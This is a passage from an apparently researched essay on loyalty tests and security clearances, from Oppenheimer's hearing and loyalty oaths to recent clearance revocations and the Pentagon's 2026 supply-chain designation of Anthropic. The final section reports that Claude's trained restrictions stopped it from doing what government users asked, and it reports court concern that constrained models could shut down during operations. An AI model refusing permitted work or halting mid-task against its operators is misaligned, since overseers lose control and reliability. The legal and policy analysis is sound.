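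A unanimous finding that Oppenheimer was loyal would have settled the matter under Truman's original standard, but under the 1953 standard the board could still count a lack of enthusiasm against him. Evans, who dissented, found no testimony showing that Oppenheimer had hindered the bomb's development.

The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) voted four to one to deny Oppenheimer access, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The majority said that neither they nor the Gray board had relied on his views about the hydrogen bomb. That is hard to reconcile with the board's complaint about his disturbing conduct in the hydrogen bomb program. The majority based their decision on his "character" and associations. This part of the case against him was substantial. In 1943 he had told a military intelligence officer a false story about a Soviet attempt to get atomic secrets through his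 friend Haakon Chevalier, and for months he had refused to name Chevalier. He met Chevalier again in Paris in December 1953. A cautious official could have refused almost anyone a clearance for lying to investigators about espionage.

But the government had known about much of this for years and had let him keep his clearance. The hydrogen bomb also came up again, this time as a question of honesty. Oppenheimer testified that his committee had been "surprisingly unanimous" in October 1949, although one absent member had written to him before the meeting that he had been unable to conclude that the country should forgo the weapon. The majority listed this testimony among six examples of bad character. An adviser who had supported the bomb would probably not have been questioned about how a committee had divided more than four years earlier.

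In a separate Atomic Energy Commission opinion, Commissioner Thomas Murray insisted that sincere moral opposition to a policy need not make someone a security risk, and that the government "cannot command a citizen's enthusiasm". Yet he was the one commissioner who called Oppenheimer disloyal, because he measured loyalty by obedience to the security system. Henry Smyth, the only dissenter, had read the whole file and wrote in his opinion that he was confident Oppenheimer would keep every secret entrusted to him.

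The Council of the American Physical Society warned that advisers who feared treatment like Oppenheimer's might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid", the Federation of American Scientists reported. The Council's members had a professional stake in the matter, but their prediction follows from the incentives. Oppenheimer had given his view because the government asked for it, just as Captain Tilley reported his doubts because an Air Force regulation required him to.

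In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the 1954 decision. She found that the Commission had broken its own rules and that its leaders had been more interested in discrediting him in debates over nuclear policy than in protecting secrets. The American Spectator's *The Undeserved Rehabilitation of J. Robert Oppenheimer* argues that the original revocation was right. One can agree that his lies justified it and still object that his enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb should not have been considered.

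### Oaths to a constitution, a leader or a creed

Loyalty boards had to investigate what people believed, while a loyalty oath makes people declare it themselves. An oath takes little work to administer, but a spy can sign it as easily as anyone else. Congress imposed one on officers and officials in 1778, and Rackow records that it was ultimately considered a failure because the traitors of the time had all sworn it.

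An oath to a constitution, like the one American officers swear, gives people a reason to refuse an order that violates it. In August 1934, after President Hindenburg died, German soldiers had to swear "unconditional obedience" to Adolf Hitler by name. Civil servants also swore loyalty and obedience to him. An order from Hitler could hardly violate an oath to obey Hitler, so a soldier who wanted to refuse one had to break his word. This burdened only people who took promises seriously. Some officers later gave the oath as their reason for not joining the resistance, though it may have been a convenient excuse, and the officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944 had sworn the same oath.

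A third type of oath requires people to deny holding certain beliefs or memberships. In 1949 the University of California's governing board told its staff to swear that they were not members of the Communist Party. In August 1950 it dismissed 31 professors who had refused, without accusing any of them of being Communists. The oath was meant to find secret Communists, but it removed people who objected to the oath itself. Ernst Kantorowicz, a medieval historian who had fought against Communists in Munich in 1919, also refused to sign. He had given up his chair in Frankfurt in 1934 to avoid swearing loyalty to Hitler. By 1952 the state had its own oath of this type, and California's Supreme Court ordered the university to take the dismissed professors back because only the state could set such an oath.

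The US Supreme Court at first allowed disclaimer oaths. In *Garner v. Board of Public Works* (1951), it let Los Angeles require its employees to swear that they had not recently advocated violent overthrow of the government or belonged to a group that did. But a year later, in *Wieman v. Updegraff*, it struck down Oklahoma's requirement that its employees swear they had not belonged to any organization on the federal Attorney General's list. The Court objected that the requirement punished people who had joined a group without knowing what it stood for.

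In *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), the Court next rejected a vague Washington State oath that required teachers to promote respect for the flag and American institutions. It pointed out that conscientious people, unsure what they had promised, would avoid anything that might break the oath. Less scrupulous teachers would sign it without changing their behavior.

Barbara Elfbrandt, a Quaker schoolteacher in Arizona, refused to take an oath that exposed knowing members of the Communist Party to prosecution. The Supreme Court ruled for her 5–4 in *Elfbrandt v. Russell* (1966), holding that people who join an organization without sharing its illegal aims pose no threat as citizens or employees. *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967) applied the same reasoning to professors in New York. In 1974 President Nixon amended Eisenhower's order to require that a member specifically intend to further an organization's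 illegal aims, and he abolished the Attorney General's list.

*Cole v. Richardson* (1972) allowed governments to keep requiring some loyalty oaths. Lucretia Richardson, a researcher at a state hospital in Boston, lost her job for refusing to swear that she would uphold the federal and state constitutions and "oppose" the violent or illegal overthrow of the government. The Supreme Court upheld the oath by four votes to three. It read the promise to oppose overthrow as a commitment to live by constitutional processes that did not require any particular action. The dissenters thought an ordinary person could not know that the oath had this limited meaning.

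A state may therefore ask employees to promise to support the Constitution, but it may not make them swear that they hold no forbidden beliefs, or that they have never belonged to a lawful group whose illegal aims they did not share. People who might refuse orders have little to fear from the oath the Court allowed, since many of them would refuse because they had sworn it.

### West Germany's Radicals Decree

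West Germany had reason to worry about disloyal officials, because many judges and civil servants of the Weimar Republic had despised it and then served Hitler. In January 1972 Chancellor Willy Brandt and the state premiers agreed on what became known as the Radicals Decree. It required anyone in public service to be ready to defend the free democratic order at all times. Membership in an organization hostile to the constitution, even a legal one, raised a doubt that would usually be enough to reject an applicant.

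The decree applied far beyond sensitive posts, since teachers, postal workers and train drivers were often civil servants too. The authorities ran about 3.5 million checks with the domestic intelligence service. The most often cited figures are about 1,250 rejected applicants and 265 dismissals, or fewer than one rejection for every 2,500 checks. Brandt later called the decree a mistake. The federal government stopped routine checks in 1979, and Bavaria was the last state to stop them, in 1991.

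Dorothea Vogt taught German and French at a secondary school in Lower Saxony and was an active member of the German Communist Party, a legal party. The state suspended her in 1986 and later dismissed her, although nobody had complained about her teaching or accused her of indoctrinating her pupils. In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to nine that the dismissal had violated her freedom of expression and association. The court accepted that a democracy may demand loyalty from its civil servants, but objected to a duty so absolute that it took no account of a person's job or conduct at work.

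The ruling helped people who already had posts. In two German cases in 1986, the same court had treated similar complaints as disputes about access to the civil service, which the European Convention on Human Rights does not guarantee. A government that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to screen people out before appointing them.

### Real spies, and the people who stayed

Defenders of the American programs were right that the Soviet Union had spies in the government. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy reports that Army codebreakers began to read Soviet intelligence messages in 1946, in a project later known as Venona, and that the messages identified some of these spies. According to a summary on EncycloSearch, Soviet intelligence claimed more than 200 people in the United States as agents or contacts. The summary also quotes the commission's chairman,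 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who found the proof of Soviet spy networks "overwhelming".

Being named in a message did not prove guilt. In its history of the project, NSA (1995) warned that some of the people named were public figures whose loyalty nobody had questioned, and that others may have been helping the FBI. But the decrypts make it hard to dismiss the fear of infiltration as hysteria. Truman could not show the public this evidence, and officials who knew about it could not explain their reason for caution.

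The Venona decrypts are weaker support for loyalty boards. A decrypted message cast suspicion on Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst, and FBI agents arrested her in 1949 after following her to meetings with a Soviet contact. This counterintelligence work targeted a particular suspect and did not depend on asking two million people about their associations. The Soviets learned about Venona early from a spy inside the codebreaking agency. Moynihan thought that the Communist Party was "completely neutralized" by about 1950. If he was right, the danger from the party had passed by the time the government tightened its standards in 1951 and 1953.

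Defenders also argued that the process was careful and cleared most people. In a letter, Truman withheld loyalty files from Congress, partly to protect the overwhelming majority of investigated employees who turned out to be loyal (Truman Library, 1952). But clearance did not always end an employee's troubles, as John Service found, and colleagues could see what an investigation was like.

Marie Jahoda and Stuart Cook interviewed federal employees in Washington for *Security Measures and Freedom of Thought* (1952) to learn how loyalty programs affected people who kept their jobs. They found people avoiding organizations and topics of conversation that no rule prohibited, but the study was small and exploratory and could not show how common such caution was. Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens surveyed 2,451 social scientists at American colleges in 1955 for *The Academic Mind* (1958). Nearly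 half showed some apprehension about attacks on their political views. The survey is only indirect evidence about officials with clearances, because these professors were not federal employees and could have worried without keeping quiet.

The effect on decisions is even harder to measure. Robert McNamara, defense secretary during much of the Vietnam War, wrote in his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995) that the government had badly misread China because it had driven out its best experts on the country, including John Service. McNamara had an interest in spreading the blame for the war, and presidents often ignore the experts they have. Still, when he and his colleagues decided whether to escalate, several of the people most likely to question their assumptions about China no longer had a say.

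## Are clearances now used to punish dissent, and can courts stop it?

J. Robert Oppenheimer received written charges and a hearing of nearly four weeks before he finally lost his clearance in 1954. Since January 2025, President Trump and his appointees have announced they were revoking the clearances of about a hundred named people, mostly without individual charges or a hearing. Most of these people had already left the government, so few lost a job. But anyone still serving could infer from the lists what might put their own clearance at risk.

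### Former officials, opponents and law firms

On January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearances held by 50 former officials, including former heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency. Nearly all of them had signed an open letter in 2020 suggesting that Russia might be behind the release of emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son. Trump accused the signers of election interference, and he accused former national security adviser John Bolton of improperly disclosing sensitive information in his memoir.

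The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which supports a lawyer who later sued over his clearance, argues that the signers cannot all have become security risks on the afternoon of Trump's inauguration. Nobody could have investigated them between noon, when he took office, and his signature that afternoon. Trump held against them an opinion they had published more than four years earlier, though a president might reasonably distrust people who he thinks used their intelligence credentials to sway an election.

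Trump's next list, in a memorandum of March 22, 2025, named 15 people. They included Joe Biden, New York Attorney General Letitia James and former Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco (Cappelletti, 2025, *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*), as well as Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Liz Cheney, a Republican critic of Trump. Trump also included the rest of Biden's family without naming them. His only stated reason was that their access to classified information was "no longer in the national interest". Agencies carried out the order without assessing anyone individually.

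Trump also suspended the clearances of everyone at five large law firms. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief in the firms' case, described the orders as punishment for the firms' past clients and unpaid legal work. One firm, Paul Weiss, got its clearances back a week later, after promising policy changes and the equivalent of $40 million in free legal work for causes that included some of Trump's. Those promises would not have reduced any security risk its lawyers posed, and according to the ACLU, nobody had examined whether the lawyers were still a risk.

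The other four firms sued, and four judges struck down the orders. The Justice Department told the appeals court in March 2026 that it would drop its appeals, then changed its mind, as the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders* reports.

In August 2025 the administration announced it was revoking the clearances of 37 current and former national security officials. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, published their names in a memo. She accused them as a group of politicizing intelligence, mishandling classified information or breaking professional standards, but did not say what any individual had done. This list threatened serving staff more directly than the earlier ones, because an intelligence officer cannot do the job without a clearance.

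### Frank Kendall and Air Force One

Frank Kendall, secretary of the Air Force under Biden, lost his access to classified information on August 7, 2026. According to ABC News' *Pentagon revokes former Air Force secretary's access to classified information* (2026), the Pentagon's reason was that he had disclosed classified information about Air Force One to a media outlet, which it did not name. In July, The New York Times had quoted Kendall on the jet that Qatar had given Trump. He said there had not been enough time for all the normal modifications and that he was surprised to see the plane used outside the United States.

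Kendall learned from a Pentagon social media post that he had lost his access, according to *Former Air Force Secretary To Sue Over Clearance Revocation* (Albert L, 2026), an article on the website Overt Defense. He called himself "completely mystified" and said nobody had told him what he was supposed to have revealed. He had overseen the program to replace the older presidential planes but left office in January 2025, months before Qatar gave Trump the jet.

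The accusation that Kendall revealed classified details is an ordinary ground for losing a clearance, unlike an appeal to the "national interest". If it is true, almost any government would have ended his access. His published remarks read like a general opinion about a schedule, but only someone who knows the classified details can tell whether he revealed any, and he may have said more than the newspaper printed. The ordinary rules deal with such doubts by requiring a written statement of reasons that the accused person can answer.

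Stassis (2026) reported in *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* that by mid-August Kendall was planning to sue with others who had lost clearances since January 2025.

### Questions for people still in government

Evidence about serving staff is harder to assess, because some of it comes from official documents and some from anonymous officials talking to reporters.

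In May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, published short essay questions for applicants to most federal jobs. In one, the agency asked how a commitment to the Constitution had inspired them to apply. In another, it asked how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and told them to pick one or two that were significant to them. The agency later said that leaving the answers blank would not disqualify anyone. In November 2025, unions sued over the question about presidential priorities, calling it a loyalty test.

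An elected president can fairly expect federal employees to carry out lawful policies, and the question does not ask whether applicants agree with them, but it favors enthusiastic applicants. Someone who would carry out every lawful instruction but admires none of the president's orders has to leave the answer blank or pretend. The board that judged Oppenheimer also objected to his lack of enthusiasm.

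Officials have also confirmed that they use polygraphs to look for leaks. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's chief of staff ordered a leak investigation that could include polygraphs. The Department of Homeland Security acknowledged the same year that it was testing its employees. Finding leakers is a normal part of protecting secrets, so these tests are not in themselves loyalty tests.

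The questions examiners ask can turn security clearances into a way to punish dissent. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the FBI had asked some senior employees during polygraphs whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel. The FBI declined to discuss the report. If it is right, the bureau was using a security procedure to find out who had criticized him, which is unrelated to protecting secrets.

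Reuters reported in October 2025, citing unnamed officials, that the Pentagon had asked military officials to sign non-disclosure agreements about its operations in Latin America, which include the boat strikes. Everyone with a clearance has already promised to protect classified information, so it is unclear what the new agreements would add. They could make an officer with doubts about a strike more nervous about consulting a lawyer.

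That autumn, The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was considering a much larger plan for non-disclosure agreements and random polygraphs, covering more than 5,000 people at its headquarters. The Pentagon disputed the report, and the plan may never have gone beyond a draft.

### What the Supreme Court decided in Egan

People who challenge a revocation in court have to overcome *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval submarine facility because the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record. The Navy had followed its procedures and given him a chance to respond. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals against dismissal. The Court had to decide whether the law let the board review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance.

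The Supreme Court ruled that the board could not review the merits of a clearance denial. It reasoned that the president controls access to national security information, mainly because he is commander in chief, and that nobody has a right to a clearance. Granting one means predicting whether a person might someday give away secrets, perhaps under pressure, and the Court held that an outside body without expertise could not sensibly review that prediction. The board could still check whether the agency had followed the required procedures.

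Egan had not claimed that the Navy violated his constitutional rights, so the Court did not decide how courts should treat such a claim. It also left Congress free to provide for more review.

A few months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court considered the case of a man the CIA had fired after he told the agency he was gay. The law allowed the CIA's director to dismiss anyone whenever he thought it advisable. The Court still let the man pursue his constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly barred courts from hearing them. Most of the justices in the *Egan* majority joined that opinion, which the ACLU takes as a sign that they never meant *Egan* to block constitutional cases.

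Federal appeals judges in Washington, where people often bring such lawsuits, have since distinguished between the decision about a person's clearance and how the government reached it.

| Case | What the person challenged | Could a court hear it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Greenberg* (1993) | Intrusive questions on a security form | Yes |
| *Rattigan* (2012) | A colleague's knowingly false report to security officials | Yes |
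| *Lee* (2024) | A revocation after polygraphs that he called discriminatory | No |

In *Greenberg*, the judges compared the questions to searching employees' homes without a warrant. They reasoned that even if the president alone decides who gets a clearance, he may not gather evidence in any way he likes. That reasoning does little to help someone who objects to the decision itself. In *Lee*, the court would not hear Lee's constitutional claims, including one about free speech, because they challenged the reasons for revoking the clearance.

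Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, a physicist in Pennsylvania, ran into the same obstacle in 2010. The Department of Energy had revoked his clearance after he publicly criticized the FBI and American foreign policy. In *El-Ganayni v. U.S. Department of Energy*, a federal appeals court agreed that it could hear constitutional claims about the process, but it rejected his free speech claim. To win, he would have had to disprove the department's security reasons, which no court may examine.

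### Zaid v. Executive Office of the President

Mark Zaid, one of the 15 people on the March 2025 list, is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and other government employees. He had held a clearance for more than 20 years. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes how he became a target. In 2019 he represented the intelligence officer whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment, and Trump called him a "sleazeball". In February 2025 he sued on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Four days later, a news outlet reported that Trump planned to revoke his clearance.

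Three agencies then cut off his access, and he could no longer read a whistleblower complaint he had helped a client file. Gabbard's office said in a press release that the people on the list had "abused public trust for political purposes". In an interview, she agreed that the revocations had been "fun".

Zaid sued in May 2025. The government replied that *Egan* barred judicial review, and that Trump's memorandum was itself the kind of individual judgment that judges may not question. It also argued that the memorandum overrode the usual procedures, and that Trump had an obvious legitimate reason, protecting classified information.

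Judge Amir Ali rejected all of these arguments on December 23, 2025. The memorandum did not mention national security, and the government admitted that no agency had assessed Zaid, so there was no expert prediction for the court to overrule. The memorandum also required agencies to act "consistent with existing law", which included the procedures they had skipped.

Ali found that Zaid would probably win on three constitutional grounds. He concluded that the government had revoked Zaid's clearance solely because Zaid had represented people in disputes with it, which the First Amendment protects. He also found that the government had damaged Zaid's reputation and career without any process, and had deprived Zaid's clients of the lawyer they had chosen.

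The judge let three other claims go forward, including one that "national interest" is too vague a standard. Clearance holders could not tell from the phrase what to avoid, except by guessing which causes the president disliked. The Supreme Court raised a similar objection to Washington State's loyalty oath in 1964.

Ali ordered the government not to apply the memorandum to Zaid. The order covers nobody else on the list, and agencies may still revoke his clearance for other reasons through the ordinary process. The government appealed but did not ask for a stay, so Zaid got his clearance back on January 13, 2026. Law360's *ZAID v. EXECUTIVE OFFICE OF THE PRESIDENT et al* reports that the government told the judge intelligence agencies might try to revoke it again for new reasons. They had not done so by late March, when his lawyers filed the *Zaid appellate brief* (2026).

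Three appeals judges, two appointed by President Obama and one by Trump, heard the case together with the law firms' cases on May 14, 2026. Law & Crime's *'A blank check for forbidden government retaliation'* reports that Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, stressed that Zaid had received no notice, investigation, interview or appeal. Judge Neomi Rao, the Trump appointee, asked what would happen if a president canceled the executive orders that set out the clearance process and then decided one person's clearance himself. Lowell answered that a court could still ask how the president had done it. Rao replied that the substance of a revocation is "just not for the Article III courts", meaning the federal judiciary.

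Her question exposes a weakness in Ali's reasoning. Presidents created most of the clearance procedures by executive order, and a president can rewrite them. The decision and the process are also harder to separate than Ali suggested. To find retaliation, he had to reject the government's claim that Trump was protecting secrets, which meant judging why Trump acted. That was easy here because the memorandum gave no security reason and Trump had insulted Zaid in public. It would have been much harder if the memorandum had included one plausible sentence about Zaid's handling of documents.

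The Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) page listed the appeal as argued and awaiting a decision. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page of the same name, with a court docket updated in late July, still described the case as ongoing.

### The case for leaving it to the president

The government holds that the Constitution gives the executive branch alone the power to decide who may see its secrets. The Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026) summarizes the appeal brief in which the government argues that judges have no standards for deciding whom to trust, even when the dispute is presented as constitutional.

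Much of this is persuasive. As with missile crews, officials sometimes have to act on a suspicion before they have proof. If a court wrongly restores a spy's access, voters will blame the president, who had no choice, and they cannot vote out the judge. Officials also cannot ignore what people say. An analyst who writes online that leaking is a moral duty gives her agency good reason to worry. A judge would have to read the agency's files to decide whether it was punishing her opinion or protecting those files. Many employees who lose a clearance have criticized a boss at some point, so many could claim retaliation.

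Former officials also have a weak claim to access. They no longer make decisions, and a president who does not want their advice has little reason to share secrets with them.

The ACLU answers that the president is commander in chief of the armed forces but not of the State Department or NASA, which also need cleared staff. Congress has power here too, because it makes the rules for the armed forces, and it has already prohibited revoking employees' clearances in retaliation for lawful whistleblowing. That law would be unconstitutional if the president's authority were exclusive.

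The government's position also has consequences that few people would accept. In its brief, the ACLU imagines a president who revokes the clearances of all women and Catholics. Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* that the administration's lawyer told the judges at the May hearing that they could not review a revocation even if the president had based it on race, religion, or someone's refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. On that view, the remedies are elections and impeachment. Those might work against a president who revoked every Catholic's clearance, but Congress will not impeach a president over one major's clearance.

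The arguments for presidential control give judges good reason to defer when a trained official has assessed someone and made a prediction, but they are much weaker when no official has done so. Ali's ruling depends on that difference and would still let the president revoke any clearance through the ordinary process. But the appeals court could easily disagree. A divided panel of the same court later accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons for excluding the AI company Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

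### What a court could do for a serving officer

Even a complete victory for Zaid would do little to protect most potential refusers. Suppose a major in an approval position keeps asking for legal review of strikes, her commander reports her as disruptive, and she loses her clearance through the ordinary process. She received the individual assessment that Zaid was denied, so under *Lee* a court could not consider whether the adjudicator was wrong about her. If her commander knowingly lied, she might try to extend *Rattigan*, an employment discrimination case, to her own, but the commander may sincerely find her disruptive.

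The major's other arguments would also be weaker than Zaid's. Ali found that the government had harmed Zaid's reputation because officials had publicly accused him of dishonesty. He accepted that losing a clearance does not by itself mark anyone as disloyal, so an agency would have a better defense if it removed the major without publicly attacking her. The First Amendment may not help her either, because the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that it does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. If her job is to advise on strikes, her objections are probably part of those duties, though a letter to a newspaper might have more protection.

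Courts are more useful when an agency breaks its own rules. Captain Tilley and Lieutenant VanderMolen both won on that basis. Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reports that in July 2026 a divided federal appeals court ruled that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to let officers fired over their work on diversity and accessibility appeal. The government has asked the full court to reconsider. Losing their jobs gave these officers something definite to challenge, but even so they won only a chance to appeal within the government.

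The major's commander can move her to a logistics office at the same rank and pay without firing her or changing her clearance. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar complaint in *Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953). The Army had drafted Orloff, a psychiatrist, under a law for doctors. He refused to say whether he had ever been a Communist, so the Army would not make him an officer. The Court declined to intervene, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that "judges are not given the task of running the Army".

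There are good reasons for that rule. Armies move people constantly, and a commander who had to defend every transfer in court could not run a unit. But it means the easiest way to remove a potential refuser is also the one courts are least likely to examine. The major would still have her rank, pay and clearance, so a judge would have little to restore. Even if she persuaded a court to ask why she had been moved, her replacement would already have been approving strikes for months.

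## Can a supplier be excluded as a security risk because it might refuse?

The Pentagon vets companies as well as people. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency spent 18 months vetting the AI company Anthropic before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI model, Claude, for two purposes, and the Pentagon concluded that it could no longer trust the company. It did not accuse Anthropic of spying or losing secrets. A federal judge in California struck down one version of the designation in August, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another in September.

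### What a supply chain risk is

In procurement law, a supply chain risk is the danger that someone will tamper with technology the government buys. For example, a manufacturer working for a hostile state could hide code in a router to copy military messages. An official who finds such a risk can bar the supplier from an agency's contracts and stop other contractors from using its products in their work for the agency. The label typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026).

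Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two laws against Anthropic, and the difference in their wording helps explain why the courts disagreed.

| | 2011 law (section 3252) | 2018 law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
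| Notice to the supplier | The law does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless the matter is urgent |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful (September 25) |

Congress passed the older law because it worried that a globalized computer industry had left military networks open to attack. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an agency head exclude information technology that poses a national security risk. Under both laws, the official must state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

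"Any person" is broader than "adversary", and someone can manipulate how a product works without being an enemy. But both definitions begin with sabotage and malicious functions, so neither clearly covers a supplier who openly states what its product may not do.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

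The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values.

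The Pentagon objected to a private company restricting the military more than the law does. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Few commanders would want an operation to wait for such a call.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

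The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he signed the formal designations, and the Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

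The formal designations were much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advised clients that the contract clauses under the 2011 law applied only to covered defense work and left contractors free to use Claude elsewhere. The government later conceded in court that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider ban.

Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to file two cases because the 2018 law sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

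### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a financial loss to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* page.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. He started from the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, as well as into its contracts. The company trains Claude to follow principles it calls a constitution, and it admits that it can prevent Claude from performing tasks it objects to. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from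 doing what government users asked.

Katsas then discussed a recent dispute over whether the contractual prohibitions applied to a military operation already under way overseas. After that dispute, the Pentagon could not be certain that Claude would work as it needed. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding the kind of risk the 2018 law covers. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained AI models could shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The majority thought it was Hegseth's job to weigh the risks of a new technology.

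The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the exclusion did not punish speech, because the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. It held that the process was fair because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a chance to contest them.

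This reasoning does not require the supplier to be hostile, since a commander whose software stops in the middle of a battle is no better off if the vendor meant well. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* says that a vendor who can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology can create an operational risk without intending sabotage. The institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public.

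Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, while Katsas and Rao focused on how unpredictable AI is. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, her dissent concerned the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. The summary states that she argued Anthropic did fit the definition, but this must be a slip, since that would have been a reason to join the majority.

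There is a good case for reading the definition narrowly, because courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Here, "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and data theft, none of which resembles a restriction a supplier writes into a contract. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words suggest it had other threats in mind.

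On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not agreed to a rehearing by November 20. Morse predicted that day that it would, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

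### Why Judge Lin found retaliation

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin reviewed the designation under the 2011 law, along with Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin found direct evidence of motive in the government's words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". A four-page memo by Michael, the only analysis behind the designation, listed several reasons why the risk had grown, including that Anthropic had acted "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

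The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that it had not proved this. The Pentagon had accepted the same prohibitions for two years without calling them a security risk, and it first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute became public.

She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process by blacklisting it before telling it why. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. If officials had asked first, the company could have explained that this was impossible. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see what users type, change the model or shut it down. Any new version has to pass the Pentagon's tests first. The government stopped defending this part of the memo in court and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly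 corrupt a future version.

Lin read the 2011 law as aimed at hacking and other covert acts, so it did not cover a company that argued openly over a contract. She did not think a vendor that "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms" was therefore a potential adversary. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules. Hegseth had not discussed any less intrusive measures. Regulations assign the risk assessment to the Pentagon's intelligence chief, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

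Finally, Lin concluded that security was probably a pretext. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which made little sense if he thought the company might sabotage the model. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

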